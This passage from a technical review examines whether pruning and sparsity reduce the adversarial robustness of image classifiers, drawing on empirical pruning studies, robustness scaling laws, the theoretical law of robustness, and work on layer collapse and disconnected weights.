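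This weakens the inference from failed small networks to pruned ones, because pruning can remove weights after they have contributed to training. Pruning still lowered robust accuracy, from 49.31% in a full-width ResNet (width 16) to 47.19% in a version pruned to width 4, 42.86% at width 2 and 37.99% at width 1. Ye and colleagues removed whole filters here, so the experiment also provides little evidence about scattered zeros.

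Ye and colleagues also noticed that an adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero than a naturally trained one, and concluded that it would be harder to prune. That would fit the idea that robust networks use more of their weights. But Mądry and colleagues found that the weights outside the first layer of their robust MNIST network tended to be sparser, so the pattern is not general.

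### Sparse networks trained from scratch

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the most direct evidence that sparsity lowers accuracy more under adversarial training, in an appendix to *HYDRA*, a paper mainly about a pruning method. They fixed the sparsity of a small network, VGG4, before training and trained a separate copy from scratch at each sparsity level. At 75% sparsity, robust accuracy was 74% of the dense network's for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 79% for 2/255, while clean accuracy was 92% of the dense network's. Larger networks such as VGG16 and WideResNet-28-4 lost robustness more slowly, but still faster than they lost clean accuracy.

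The clean accuracies in this comparison come from networks trained on ordinary examples, and the robust accuracies from networks trained on adversarial ones. The comparison therefore shows that sparsity hurts the robust task more than the ordinary task, but not that a single network loses robustness before it loses clean accuracy. Testing that requires measuring both accuracies on the same network. Sehwag and colleagues did this in another experiment with adversarially trained VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, again training the sparse ones from scratch.

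| Weight sparsity | Weights remaining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 15.3 million | 82.7% | 51.9% |
| 90% | 1.53 million | 74.7% | 45.6% |
| 95% | 765,000 | 71.5% | 42.3% |
| 99% | 153,000 | 34.4% | 24.6% |

At 90% sparsity, the network keeps nearly equal shares of its clean accuracy (90%) and robust accuracy (88%). At 99%, it keeps 42% and 47%, so clean accuracy has fallen further. Ye and colleagues' ResNets show a similar pattern. Under natural training from scratch, networks of width 1 kept 89% of the clean accuracy of networks of width 16. Under adversarial training from scratch, they kept 69% of the clean accuracy and 70% of the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, then, the extra loss of accuracy seems to come with adversarial training as a whole, and it affects both clean and robust accuracy.

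### An early study of pruned networks

Most engineers prune a network that already works, a case that training from scratch leaves out. The workshop paper *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) tested this case. It was one of the two conflicting studies that Guo and colleagues cited.

They trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, pruned it once by magnitude and retrained it. With natural training, removing 98% of the weights left clean accuracy at 99.0% but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 70.3% to 47.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and from 30.4% to 11.3% at 0.2. Under PGD at a budget of 0.3, the dense network's accuracy was already 0.3%, so that test could not show a further loss.

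The gap also appeared in single networks trained against PGD.

| Pruning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| 85% of weights | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| 94% of weights | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| 40% of filters | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| 65% of filters | 98.9% | 75.4% |

Robust accuracy clearly drops before clean accuracy here, most of all under filter pruning, where clean accuracy falls by 0.1 points and robust accuracy by 17.1. Wang, Ding and colleagues suspect that the pruned network can no longer form the complex boundary needed to separate whole balls of perturbed inputs. MNIST may exaggerate the contrast, since a digit classifier can lose many weights and still classify clean images well, and a perturbation budget of 0.3 is large.

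Wang, Ding and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. They pruned a WideResNet-28-4 and trained it against PGD at a budget of 8/255. With less than half of its weights removed, the network was slightly more accurate and robust than the dense one. At 70% sparsity, it had 87.5% clean accuracy and 47.3% robust accuracy, against 87.3% and 47.1% for the dense network. Between 80% and 94% sparsity, it was still more robust than the dense network, but its clean accuracy fell. These gains are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning always reduces robustness before accuracy. The disagreement with Guo and colleagues is partly one of emphasis, because Wang, Ding and colleagues based their main conclusion on heavily pruned networks and reported the mild gains in an appendix.

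### How robust accuracy grows with model size

Later work on dense networks has made the relation between size and robustness more precise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. From these runs they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from model size and the amount of data. For ideal synthetic data, one of them is

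L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

Under this formula, removing weights always raises the loss, but by less in larger networks. Halving N adds A(2^α − 1)/N^α to the loss. If α were 0.5, halving a network would raise the loss ten times as much as halving one with a hundred times as many weights.

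More data can also make up for fewer weights. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with the same compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million, but on more images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher. They estimate that halving the compute-optimal model size increases the training compute needed to reach the same loss by only about 10%. Their most robust network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%. The formula puts the ceiling near 90%, and tests with three people suggest this is because some attacked images no longer look like their original class, even to a person.

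Progress on this benchmark has since slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model against perturbations of up to 8/255 was a modified WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, with 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so even very large robust networks lose some accuracy.

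The range is wider on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracies of four robust models at a budget of 4/255.

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
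| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

From the smallest model to the most robust one, robust accuracy rises by 20 points and clean accuracy by fewer than 9. The capacity view predicts this pattern, but the models also differ in design, and ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule, so size alone may account for much less of the gap.

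Robustness also depends on where in the network the weights are. *GRAPE* (2026) notes that larger models are often more robust, but cites an earlier finding that shrinking a network's last stage can improve robustness. It proposes starting adversarial training with a small network and adding capacity as training proceeds, the reverse of pruning.

Two other results suggest that capacity makes robust learning more efficient. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn a synthetic task from examples in their input. The number of extra examples needed to withstand an attack grew with the square of the attack's radius, and grew more slowly in models with more capacity. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training is needed to cut an attack's success rate on language models to 10%. The compute needed rose less than proportionally with model size, and the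 fitted exponent stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 when any one model size was left out of the fit. At those rates, a model ten times as large needs about four times the compute.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an apparently simpler law for vision models, in which average attack success falls by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in model size. This is weak evidence about adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which involves a search for the worst change within a budget.

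### Whether the losses are the end of the same curve

Those who hold that moderate sparsity improves robustness can attribute most of these losses to over-pruning. The survey *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2020) presents the gain from proper sparsity and the harm from over-pruning as two parts of one finding. On this reading, a small network has no surplus weights and starts near the point where further pruning reduces robustness, so experiments that prune it show only the loss.

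The sizes of the networks fit this reply. VGG4 has 460,000 weights, so at 75% sparsity it keeps about 115,000, fewer than the 153,000 that VGG16 keeps at 99%. Sehwag and colleagues' finding that larger networks lose robustness more slowly also fits, as does the scaling law. So does the contrast within the study by Wang, Ding and colleagues, whose mild gains came from a WideResNet with about six million weights. Surplus capacity may itself do harm, since Bai and colleagues cite work on medical images in which networks designed for large photograph collections were too big for the task and less robust.

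The reply explains the steep fall in small networks better than it explains a rise in large ones. VGG16 starts with 15.3 million weights, and at 90% sparsity it still had over three times as many as a dense VGG4, yet its robust accuracy was already 6.3 points below that of the dense VGG16. That sparse network was trained from scratch, however, and Ye and colleagues' results show how much such training can understate what a network of a given size can do. When Sehwag and colleagues instead pruned a trained VGG16 by magnitude to the same sparsity and retrained it, robust accuracy still fell by 4.2 points, whereas Wang, Ding and colleagues' pruned WideResNet was more robust at that sparsity than its dense original.

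## How many parameters robust learning requires in theory

Unlike experiments on particular networks, theorems can show, under stated assumptions, whether every small network is fragile or only those that training happens to find. The best-known theorems limit how smooth a model with a given number of parameters can be if it fits noisy training data. A neural network's parameters are mostly its weights.

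### The two-layer conjecture

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, trained on n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability. They conjectured that any such network that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/k).

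Fitting the labels takes only about n/d neurons, or one for every d points. If the conjecture holds, a network of that size has a Lipschitz constant of order √d, and keeping the constant level as d grows takes about n neurons, or one per point. When Bubeck and colleagues trained networks on random data in a small experiment, the steepest gradient they found stayed roughly level with n neurons but grew in proportion to √d with 10n/d neurons.

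A smooth fit is possible with n neurons, one for each training point. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so a ReLU neuron can output a nonzero value at one training point and zero at all the others. Adding up n such neurons, each multiplied by its point's label, fits the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The conjecture implies that far fewer neurons cannot fit the data this smoothly.

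Bubeck and colleagues proved some special cases of the conjecture, and *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved it for bounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed that restriction, proving the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Much of the conjecture remains open for other activations.

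### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and most other models with adjustable parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters has a mean squared error on its n training examples that is at least τ below the noise level σ². Then, with high probability over the draw of the examples, its Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm satisfies

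L ≥ (τ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. For L to stay constant, p must be about nd, so a smooth fit takes roughly d times as many parameters as a fit alone. This is close to the best possible result, because a sum of n smooth bumps, one centred on each training point, needs only n(d + 1) parameters.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Formally, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

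P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

where c measures how loosely the inputs concentrate. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, provided the mixture has far fewer components than there are examples.

A lower bound of this kind requires noisy labels, because without noise the model class could contain a smooth function that predicts every label. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and a model whose error is below σ² has memorised some of the noise.

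The parameters must also have bounded size, and a small change in them must change the output only slightly. Otherwise, one parameter could store an unlimited amount of information in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that can match at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points. Its Lipschitz constant is only of order d^1.5, whereas the formula with p = 1 would require a constant that grows exponentially with d.

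*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) shows that the dependence on n, d and p stays the same when inputs concentrate less tightly, when models have several outputs, or when inputs depend on one another. With K outputs, however, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K unless the noise is independent of the input.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

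To fit labels assigned by coin toss, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L must output +1 on about half the training inputs and −1 on the rest. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function cannot output both values often, and at least one of them has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting all n labels requires that value about n/2 times, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

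With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large:

exp( log N − nd/L² )

The chance that one of the N functions fits the noise is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N). A network with continuous weights can compute infinitely many functions, but nearby weight settings give nearly the same function, so a fine grid of settings approximates them all. With p weights and 1,000 grid values per weight, N is 1000^p and log N is about 6.9p. The bound on L is then √(nd/p), up to a factor that depends on the grid. A pruned network has fewer weights and can compute fewer distinct functions, so a smooth one is less likely to fit the noise by chance.

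### What the law implies for pruning

If p counts only surviving weights, pruning to sparsity s replaces p with p(1 − s). The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − s), the square root of the compression ratio.

| Weight sparsity | Compression ratio | Growth of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.4× |
| 90% | 10× | 3.2× |
| 95% | 20× | 4.5× |
| 99% | 100× | 10× |

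The bound rises smoothly with sparsity, so the law alone does not predict a sudden drop in robustness. In the lottery-ticket experiments of Wang, Liao and colleagues, VGG16's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was still slightly above that of the dense network, although the bound had more than tripled. Robust accuracy then fell by five points between 90% and 95% sparsity, while the bound grew by a further 1.4×, the same factor as between 0% and 50%.

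The law allows robustness to improve with moderate pruning and then decline if the dense network starts well above its lower bound. Suppose the network's Lipschitz constant is 10 and the bound is 2. At 96% sparsity, the bound grows by a factor of 1/√0.04 = 5 and reaches 10. Up to that point, pruning can leave the constant unchanged or even lower it. Beyond it, a network that still fits the noise must have a constant above 10, and at 99% sparsity the constant must be at least 20.

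To locate the turning point this way, we would need to know how far real networks are above the bound, and the proven constants are too small to help. If a model with 100,000 parameters exactly fits pure-noise labels on 60,000 Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1, Peter's explicit constants give a lower bound of at most about 0.02 on its Lipschitz constant. Yet two typical inputs are only about 1.4 apart, so any function that goes from −1 at one to +1 at the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but as they stand, the bound shows how the requirement scales without giving a useful estimate of its size.

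The law also stops applying when a pruned network can no longer fit any noise. Peter proves that fitting below the noise level takes a number of parameters at least proportional to n, for a fixed τ and up to logarithmic factors, so a heavily pruned network may have too few. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law would also not apply if training stopped at the noise level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

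### How the mask changes the count

Counting nonzero weights doesn't capture where they are, which can also change the function a network computes. Bubeck and Sellke account for this in a sparse version of their theorem. For models with at most q nonzero parameters out of p, the term p·log A in the bound becomes q·log(pA), where A reflects how fine the grid of parameter settings must be. The extra log p per nonzero weight covers the possible choices of which weights are nonzero (the masks), of which there are at most about p^q. For a fixed q, adding more possible positions for the nonzero weights therefore increases the term only logarithmically.

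In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) define an effective parameter count that depends on how the mask was chosen. It is the number of surviving weights, up to a logarithmic factor, plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data, which is how many bits the mask reveals about the data. A mask chosen without looking at the data adds nothing, while one found by repeated training and pruning can add at most the logarithm of the number of possible masks. For a network of a million weights, that maximum is about 469,000 bits at 90% sparsity and 81,000 bits at 99%.

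From this, Kumar and colleagues estimate that a learned mask could raise the effective count by a factor of order log₂(1/(1 − s)), which is 3.3 at 90% sparsity and 6.6 at 99%. The estimate ignores the factor by which the theorem multiplies each surviving weight. If each weight counts for 16 bits, for example, the most informative mask lowers the growth of the bound at 99% sparsity only from 10× to 8.2×. Under this bound, a learned mask may therefore offset little of the loss from pruning.

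Mutual information is impractical to compute in all but tiny networks, so Kumar and colleagues measured how many noisy training examples sparse networks could memorise. At the same sparsity, networks pruned through repeated training memorised more than networks pruned before training. This supports the idea that a learned mask adds capacity, but they did not test the networks against adversarial attacks. Gilles's finding that randomly pruned networks matched the dense network only at low sparsity fits their theory, but it also fits any other account in which some weights matter more than others.

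For structured pruning, Shmalo gives another bound, which depends on the number of distinct kinks in a two-layer ReLU network and holds for weights of any size. A neuron's kink is the flat surface in input space where its output switches between zero and a positive value. Removing half of the distinct kinks raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4, while removing a neuron whose kink coincides with another's does not raise it. Deleting scattered weights hardly changes this bound until whole neurons drop out. But it still raises Bubeck and Sellke's bound, which depends on the number of weights, so Shmalo's theorem does not show that unstructured pruning is harmless.

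### Comparison with real datasets

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million if every pixel counts as a dimension. But images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million, which is much closer to the observed range than 60,000, or one parameter per example.

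The experiments match the law less closely than they appear to. The jump at 200,000 parameters partly reflects the difficulty of training small networks, which Ye and colleagues showed with pruned MNIST networks. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on unseen images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They assume 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the roughly 200,000 pixel values per image. But one study they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40, which would lower the estimate to 560 million parameters. Robustness studies normally use the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million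 training images, and this would lower the estimate further to 52 million. Three of the four robust ImageNet models described earlier are larger than that.

The right dimension may still be higher than 40, because isoperimetry depends on the scale of the data as well as the number of directions in which the data vary. A d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r², so shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the effective dimension by 100. With this much uncertainty, engineers cannot use the law to determine how many weights an ImageNet network can lose.

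Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) assumes only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. According to Peter's summary of the results, the bound then becomes √(n/p), without the factor d. Pruning still raises the bound by a factor of 1/√(1 − s), but there is no longer a reason to expect that robustness takes d times as many parameters.

### Why a Lipschitz bound does not fix robust accuracy

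The Lipschitz constant L measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even though its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Even near an image, a large L does not prove fragility, because margin/L is only a lower bound on how far the image can be perturbed before its predicted label changes.

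Rescaling the scores also changes L without changing any prediction, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace L with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, they prove that when p is at least n, a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest true error in its class has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)). The proof covers finite sets of classifiers. For networks with continuous weights, they prove a similar limit on the average of margin/L. In their experiments, the average distance grew with network width.

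If p again counts surviving weights, pruning multiplies this upper limit by √(1 − s), which is 0.32 at 90% sparsity and 0.10 at 99%. An upper limit on the average distance restricts robust accuracy only when it is smaller than the attack's budget. For example, if the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of inputs can be 0.5 or further from a change of prediction, whereas a limit of 1 would allow every input to be that far away. The theorem does not specify its constant, so it does not show whether the limit is small enough to restrict a real network's robust accuracy.

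Robust accuracy also depends on unseen inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke call the link between their law and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards it. They show that when a model fits below the noise level, its robust test loss exceeds its robust training loss by at least

τ − 2Lρ√(σ² − τ) − L²ρ²

where ρ is the attack's ℓ2 budget. If L is close to zero, the gap is still at least about τ, so smoothness does not remove the cost of memorising noise. The lower bound that More and colleagues derive for L is of order n^(1/d), which does not involve the number of parameters. Their result therefore gives no prediction about pruning.

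Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the output layer and leave the first layer at its random starting values. In their setting, these models remain non-robust at any size, while some models that behave like very wide networks whose weights barely move become robust once p reaches about nd.

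### Network size and robustness on unseen inputs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study robust accuracy directly and find that a network can need to be far larger to be robust on unseen inputs than on training inputs. If the two classes are far enough apart, a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly classify all N training examples and every point within the perturbation budget around them. Their lower bound for this task is of order √(Nd) parameters.

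We cannot learn much about pruning from these limits because they are so far apart. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so Nd is about 154 million and √(Nd) is about 12,000. The VGG16 that Sehwag and colleagues trained at 99% sparsity has 153,000 weights. That is between the two limits, so the theorems do not establish whether a network this sparse could classify the whole training set robustly.

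Li and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, robustness on unseen inputs requires a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension d, even when a linear classifier has perfect clean accuracy. They place points on a regular grid in a hyperplane and then move each one slightly up or down according to its class. The hyperplane separates the classes, but an attacker can push any point back onto it. A robust classifier must therefore give the right label at every grid point, and the labels can follow any pattern. With ten positions per axis in 21 dimensions, the 20-dimensional hyperplane has 10²⁰ grid points. The number of points that a network can label in every possible way grows only polynomially with its number of weights, so the number of weights must grow exponentially with the dimension.

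With a spacing of 0.1 and MNIST's 784 dimensions, the bound is of order 10¹³⁰ parameters. No dense network comes near this size, so pruning would make no practical difference. But when the data lie on a curved surface of k dimensions, the number of parameters required grows exponentially with k, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that k is about 10 for MNIST. Their formula for this case gives a lower bound of about 2 parameters, up to an unspecified constant. Their theorems show that robust generalization can require an extremely large number of parameters, but not that it does for the datasets on which researchers have tested pruning.

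### Tasks with an accurate but fragile shortcut

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs tasks where a simple classifier can be accurate, but only a more complex one can be both accurate and robust. In one task, each input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 100,000 values, their sum lies on the correct side of zero by about 2,000 on average, so a linear classifier that adds them up is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Rounding every value back to +1 or −1 before adding would undo the attack, but rounding is nonlinear, so a linear classifier cannot do it.

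Sparsity makes linear classifiers more robust on this task but much less accurate. A classifier that uses only one value is right 51% of the time, and the attack cannot change its answer. One that adds up three values has a clean accuracy of 51.5% but a robust accuracy of only 13.3%, because the attack succeeds unless all three values agree with the label. Nakkiran proves this kind of trade-off for all linear classifiers whose weights are zero or one. Guo and colleagues also found that sparse linear classifiers resisted ℓ∞ attacks better, but on this task the gain comes from ignoring useful inputs.

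The other construction gives a stronger reason to think that robustness can require more capacity. Each input is a string of random bits plus one extra number. The label is a complicated function of the bits, but the extra number also reveals the label through a faint signal of size ε. A classifier that uses only the extra number is always right on unperturbed inputs. An attacker who can change the input by up to ε can erase the signal, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits, which can take exponentially longer.

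On a task like this, pruning could destroy a network's robustness without affecting its clean accuracy, because reading the extra number takes almost no weights. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes the related argument that, during training, networks fit simple features first and neglect robust features that are more complex. Nakkiran concedes that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a milder version, in which the function is too hard only for networks below a certain size. The construction cannot establish whether image classification contains such functions, or below what network size they are too hard, so both questions have to be tested empirically.

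## The view that lost capacity, not sparsity, causes the collapse

Pruning a network increases the fraction of its weights that are zero and leaves fewer nonzero weights. Either change could reduce robustness, and their effects can't be separated by pruning alone. Timpl and colleagues, who attribute the collapse to lost capacity, separated them by enlarging each network as they made it sparser, keeping the number of nonzero weights constant.

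### Holding the weight count fixed

The method comes from Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari's *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?* (2020). They start with a small dense network, widen its layers, and set randomly chosen weights to zero until the number of nonzero weights matches the original. They choose these weights before training and keep them at zero throughout.

For example, a layer that connects 100 neurons to 100 others has 10,000 weights. If both sides double to 200 neurons, the layer has 40,000 possible weights, and the mask must keep one in four to leave 10,000 nonzero. The layer is then 75% sparse, and each neuron receives 50 connections on average instead of 100. In a network with a single hidden layer, doubling the width only doubles the possible weights, because the numbers of pixels and classes don't change, so the mask keeps half.

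Timpl and colleagues took this to very high sparsity. Their smallest single-layer network had 128 hidden neurons, which on MNIST means 128 × (784 + 10) = 101,632 weights. Their widest had 32,768 hidden neurons. At the same weight count, that network is 99.6% sparse, with about three incoming and outgoing weights in total per hidden neuron.

### Robustness at a fixed weight count

Besides this network, they widened VGG11 and ResNet18, and trained all three designs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used four attacks: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. Under all four, accuracy rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell at extreme sparsity, where clean accuracy also fell. Dense VGG networks trained on MNIST lost the most accuracy under attack, and sparsity reduced this drop.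 Accuracy rose and fell in a similar way when they added random noise to the weights or corrupted the images, for example with blur.

Timpl and colleagues also deepened networks by duplicating layers, but report only noise and corruption tests for these networks. The best results came at modest depths. VGG networks had trouble converging when about 10% of the weights remained, while ResNets still trained with fewer. Timpl and colleagues attribute this to poor connections between layers. In a VGG network, the signal must pass through every layer, whereas a ResNet's skip connections can carry it around a very sparse one. Shallow fully connected networks also trained at high sparsity, but deeper ones had trouble converging, as VGG did.

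These results are good evidence that a network can have a large share of zero weights without becoming less robust. They are weaker evidence that having too few weights causes the collapse, because the networks in this experiment eventually collapsed without losing any weights. Either poor connectivity is a separate cause, or the number of nonzero weights is a poor measure of capacity.

### Sparsity and width rise together

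When the weight count is fixed, a network can become sparser only by growing, so the initial gain could come from the extra width rather than the zeros. Golubeva and colleagues interpret their results this way. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-18 networks. Width is the number of filters in the first layer, and the later layers scale with it. Every sparse network has 11.7 million weights, the same number as the narrowest dense one.

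| Width | Dense network | Weights in dense network | Sparse network | Weight sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.03% | 11.7 million | – | – |
| 90 | 69.11% | 22.8 million | 69.56% | 49% |
| 128 | 70.22% | 45.7 million | 70.02% | 74% |
| 181 | 70.91% | 90.7 million | 70.66% | 87% |
| 256 | 71.89% | 180.6 million | 70.53% | 94% |

Increasing the network's width from 64 to 181 without adding weights raises clean accuracy by 2.6 points. At width 181, the sparse network has 87% fewer weights than the dense one and is only 0.25 points less accurate. Clean accuracy therefore depends much more on width than on weight count here, which counts against any explanation that equates capacity with the number of nonzero weights.

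The effect can be larger in tiny networks. With 3,970 weights, a dense network of five hidden neurons reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST, while sparse networks of 80 or 160 neurons reached 96.3%.

Golubeva and colleagues also offer a tentative explanation for why accuracy peaks. They compare how similarly a network with one hidden layer responds to two inputs, before training, with how similarly an infinitely wide dense network would. For random inputs, the average squared difference is approximately

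(1/4d) · [ ¼ · (1/√p − 1)² + (d/n) · (1 − 1/π²) ]

where d is the number of input values, n is the width and p is the share of weights kept. The first term grows as the mask gets sparser, and the second shrinks as the network gets wider. With np fixed, the difference is smallest when p is about √(np/4d). For MNIST and a dense starting network of eight neurons, this gives √(8/3136) ≈ 0.05, or 95% sparsity at a width of about 160. In their experiments, test accuracy peaked at a similar width to the one that minimised the difference. This would explain a turning point without any loss of weights, but they did not apply it to adversarial attacks.

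The gain in clean accuracy also makes the robustness results harder to interpret. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that a network classifies correctly under attack, so it can rise because the network classifies more clean images correctly, even if each correct prediction is as fragile as before. Timpl and colleagues do not report what share of the correctly classified clean images were still classified correctly under attack.

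### Layer collapse and disconnected weights

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) defines layer collapse as the removal of every weight in one layer while prunable weights remain elsewhere. The network then cannot learn, however many weights it has left. In principle, a network with N weights in L layers can avoid this up to a compression ratio of N/L, with one weight left per layer. Many methods cause layer collapse at much lower compression ratios. Tanaka and colleagues found that random pruning empties the smallest layer first, magnitude pruning before training empties the widest layers, and two methods that score weights by their gradients empty the largest. Enough rounds of training and magnitude pruning can avoid the problem.

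A layer can block most of the signal well before all its weights are removed. The example here is LeNet-300-100 at 99% sparsity, with the 2,662 remaining weights divided among the layers in two different ways and placed at random within each layer. The last row is an estimate of how many of these weights lie on a path from input to output.

| Layer | Original weights | Same share removed everywhere | Last layer left dense |
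|---|---|---|---|
| First | 235,200 | 2,352 | 1,162 |
| Second | 30,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Last | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 266,200 | 2,662 | 2,662 |
| On a complete path | 266,200 | about 275 | about 2,400 |

In the uniform case, the last layer's ten weights connect at most ten of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer to the output. Those ten neurons each have about three incoming weights, which connect them to about 30 neurons in the first hidden layer. Those 30 each have about eight incoming weights. So only about 10 + 30 + 235 = 275 weights, a tenth of those that survive, affect the output. Leaving the last layer dense keeps most of the surviving weights useful, even though the first layer is then 99.5% sparse.

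Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, define effective sparsity as the share of weights that are either zero or disconnected in this way. They randomly pruned LeNet-300-100 to a nominal compression ratio of 100× and measured an effective ratio of about 1,000×, close to the estimate above. The two ratios usually differ little in moderately pruned networks, but in a ResNet-50 magnitude-pruned to just over 99% sparsity, only about a hundredth of the nonzero weights were still connected.

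Timpl and colleagues fixed the number of nonzero weights, but the number of usable weights may therefore have fallen at extreme sparsity if some had become disconnected. The final drop in robustness could then be due to lost capacity. The evidence is indirect, because neither they nor Golubeva and colleagues report how many weights were disconnected. Golubeva and colleagues also removed weights from the largest layers first, which protects the small ones. But they found that training accuracy fell at about the same width as test accuracy, which suggests that the sparsest networks had become hard to train.

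*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) directly tested the role of a single layer in a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks on devices. The network's first layer has 192 weights, three for each of its 64 filters. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer left the first layer with 38 weights and cut off 46% of its filters from the input. The network's average score across classes (macro-F1) fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Two other network designs, pruned to the same number of weights or fewer, lost at most 0.096. When Biswas left the first layer dense and pruned the rest as before, the convolutional network lost only 0.013.

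Much of this collapse could be reversed without restoring any weights. The network rescales its filters' outputs using averages recorded during training, and some of those averages were badly wrong after pruning and retraining. Recomputing them reduced the loss to 0.039. A sudden drop after pruning can therefore come from faulty rescaling in a network that still has enough capacity. Biswas did not measure adversarial robustness, so it is unknown whether the same repair would restore it.

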